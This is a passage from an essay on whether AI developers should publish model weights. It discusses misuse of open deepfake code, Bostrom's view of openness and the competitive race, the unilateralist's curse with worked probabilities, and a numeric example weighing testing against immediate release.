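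Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by faulty software from harm caused by how people use it. Open code helps people find faults. One participant described a closed deepfake program that secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which readers could have noticed if the code had been open. But open code doesn't show how people use a program that works as intended, and it makes the program easier for them to copy and adapt.

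The study covered one project, chosen because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. Companies that publish large models also have more money and choice than these volunteers did. But the interviews show how a norm that protects users can also make developers feel less responsible. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of the ethical source movement, asks whether the developers' justifications are true or merely "comforting fictions".

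The claim that misuse is inevitable is partly true. Closing this project would probably have changed little, and anyone measuring marginal risk has to account for the alternatives. But if every developer publishes because someone else would have, together they bring about the misuse that each of them calls inevitable.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

Bostrom's 2017 analysis dealt mainly with source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, not model weights. He expected more openness to be beneficial in the short term because more people could use existing techniques. For the long term, he considered two problems that very advanced AI would create: how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and how to ensure that whoever controls them serves the common good.

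Openness could make the first problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six months to make an advanced system safe after the rest of it works. If the nearest competitor is a year behind, the developer can finish the safety work and keep its lead. If the competitor is only four months behind, it would catch up two months before the work is finished, so the developer may skip the work or lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Safety measures that slow a system down also become a greater disadvantage when competition is closer.

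The same closeness reduces the chance that one group will take all the benefits, which helps with the second problem. But Bostrom thinks it would make worldwide coordination harder. If some future technology made attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers might be unable to stop one of them from using it. He also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same published design might share a flaw.

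Openness also has advantages for safety. Outside researchers may notice problems that a company's staff overlook, and Bostrom suggests that people deceive themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about how capable it is. A firm commitment to share advanced AI could also make the race to develop it less intense, because the losers would still benefit. But competitors won't rely on an openness policy that the developer can reverse, as Meta later did.

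Bostrom tentatively concludes that the political effects of closer competition would, on balance, increase the risk of a permanent catastrophe for humanity. People who prioritise those now alive might still favour openness if it brought large medical benefits sooner, since almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year. He is much more confident that openness about safety methods is good, and he generally favours openness about a developer's goals. A developer can share both without publishing its model's weights.

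Published weights also help competitors catch up, because they save others the cost of training a model. But they are only one cause of the race, since several companies with closed models are now close competitors. A leader would therefore find it hard to pause even if nobody published weights.

### When one developer can decide for everyone

Suppose ten developers have similar models that would do more harm than good if anyone published them. Each developer wants to do the right thing, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes.

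When any one of several developers can release a model, a mistaken release becomes more likely as their number grows. Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If each of *N* developers independently has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 20 developers and a *p* of 10 per cent, that chance is 88 per cent. This can happen even if no developer is greedy or biased, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

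Thomas Austin made this kind of decision in 1859, when he introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done so, but he was the one who thought a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 65 per cent figure holds only if the developers' mistakes are independent. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be only 10 per cent. But a developer that expects to profit from publishing may be more than 10 per cent likely to misjudge the danger.

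Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, including sharing evidence before deciding, which may remove the disagreement, and treating other developers' caution as evidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each developer's independent judgement is right 90 per cent of the time. A developer that judges the model safe should be 90 per cent confident. That confidence should fall to 50 per cent if one other developer disagrees, and to 10 per cent if two do.

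The third remedy is for developers to follow a group decision even when they disagree with it. If the ten developers published only after a majority vote, at least six would have to make the mistake, which would happen about once in 6,800 cases. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. Two of the three developers able to publish a model might want to, while millions of people who would be affected object. Giving only developers a vote would also leave out anyone who decided not to build such a model because it seemed too dangerous.

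Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten bodies must all approve a beneficial release, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one blocks it.

History also gives some reason to value people who act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such actions have usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to others might not have improved history overall, but reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly.

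Ellsberg's colleagues had careers to protect, so their silence was weak evidence that leaking the Pentagon Papers was wrong. Similarly, if nine companies earn money by keeping their models closed, their refusal to publish is weaker evidence of danger than nine disinterested judgements would be. Outside reviewers are therefore valuable, particularly those who gain nothing from either decision.

### A release decision in numbers

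An invented example illustrates the value of waiting. Publishing a model would bring benefits worth 100 but might cause a loss of 5,000. If the chance of the loss is *p*, publishing is worth 100 − 5,000*p*, so it breaks even when *p* is 2 per cent.

Now suppose the developer doesn't know the chance, but thinks 1 per cent and 3 per cent are equally likely. Publishing is worth 100 − 50 = 50 at 1 per cent and 100 − 150 = −50 at 3 per cent. The average is 0, so publishing now is no better than never publishing.

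Suppose a test that costs 10, including the cost of delay, can reveal which figure is right. The two results are equally likely. If the test shows 1 per cent, the developer publishes and gains 50. If it shows 3 per cent, the developer keeps the weights closed and gains nothing. The average gain is 25, or 15 after subtracting the test's cost. Waiting is worthwhile for any test that costs less than 25.

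Moral reasons can enter this calculation as weights. If users' freedom is valuable in itself, publishing is worth more than its practical benefits. If harming people is worse when they never agreed to the risk, the possible loss should count for more.

| What counts | Publish now | Test first | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical benefits and losses only | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Freedom adds 20 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
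| Freedom adds 40 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Harm to strangers counts double | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Freedom adds 40 and harm counts double | −60 | 10 | 0 |

If freedom adds more than 30 points, publishing at once is better than testing. But when the possible loss is 50 times the practical benefit, even 40 points for freedom raise the acceptable chance of that loss only from 2 to 2.8 per cent. If harm to strangers counts double and freedom adds nothing, the developer should keep the weights closed without testing, because even the better test result would leave it with no gain.

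These results depend on the test being accurate and on nobody else publishing a similar model in the meantime. If someone does, a further release has smaller benefits and less risk. Nobody can measure a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe this precisely in practice, so a real test would leave more doubt.

If users had an absolute right to the weights, the developer would have to publish them whether the chance of the loss was 1, 3 or 50 per cent, so a right works differently from an extra 40 points. Testing might help people prepare, but it couldn't change the decision. *The key to freedom* similarly calls free software a matter of right and wrong, and says that freedom applies "even to those we despise".

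Strangers could also claim an absolute right not to face a risk of grave harm that they never accepted. The developer would then have to keep the weights closed even if the risk were only 1 per cent. The two rights can't both be absolute, because whatever the developer did would violate one of them.

One solution is to limit users' right of control to programs they already use, which wouldn't entitle them to a program that nobody has offered them. The developer could then wait for the test without violating anyone's right, but on Stallman's view it shouldn't sell closed access while it waits. That would rule out the common practice of offering a model as a closed product first and watching how people use it.

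Another way is to let the danger override the right to the weights once the chance of the loss passes a set limit. In this example, the test result affects whether the right holds only if that limit is between 1 and 3 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, the developer has to publish whatever the test shows, and if it is half a per cent, the developer may keep the weights closed whatever the test shows.
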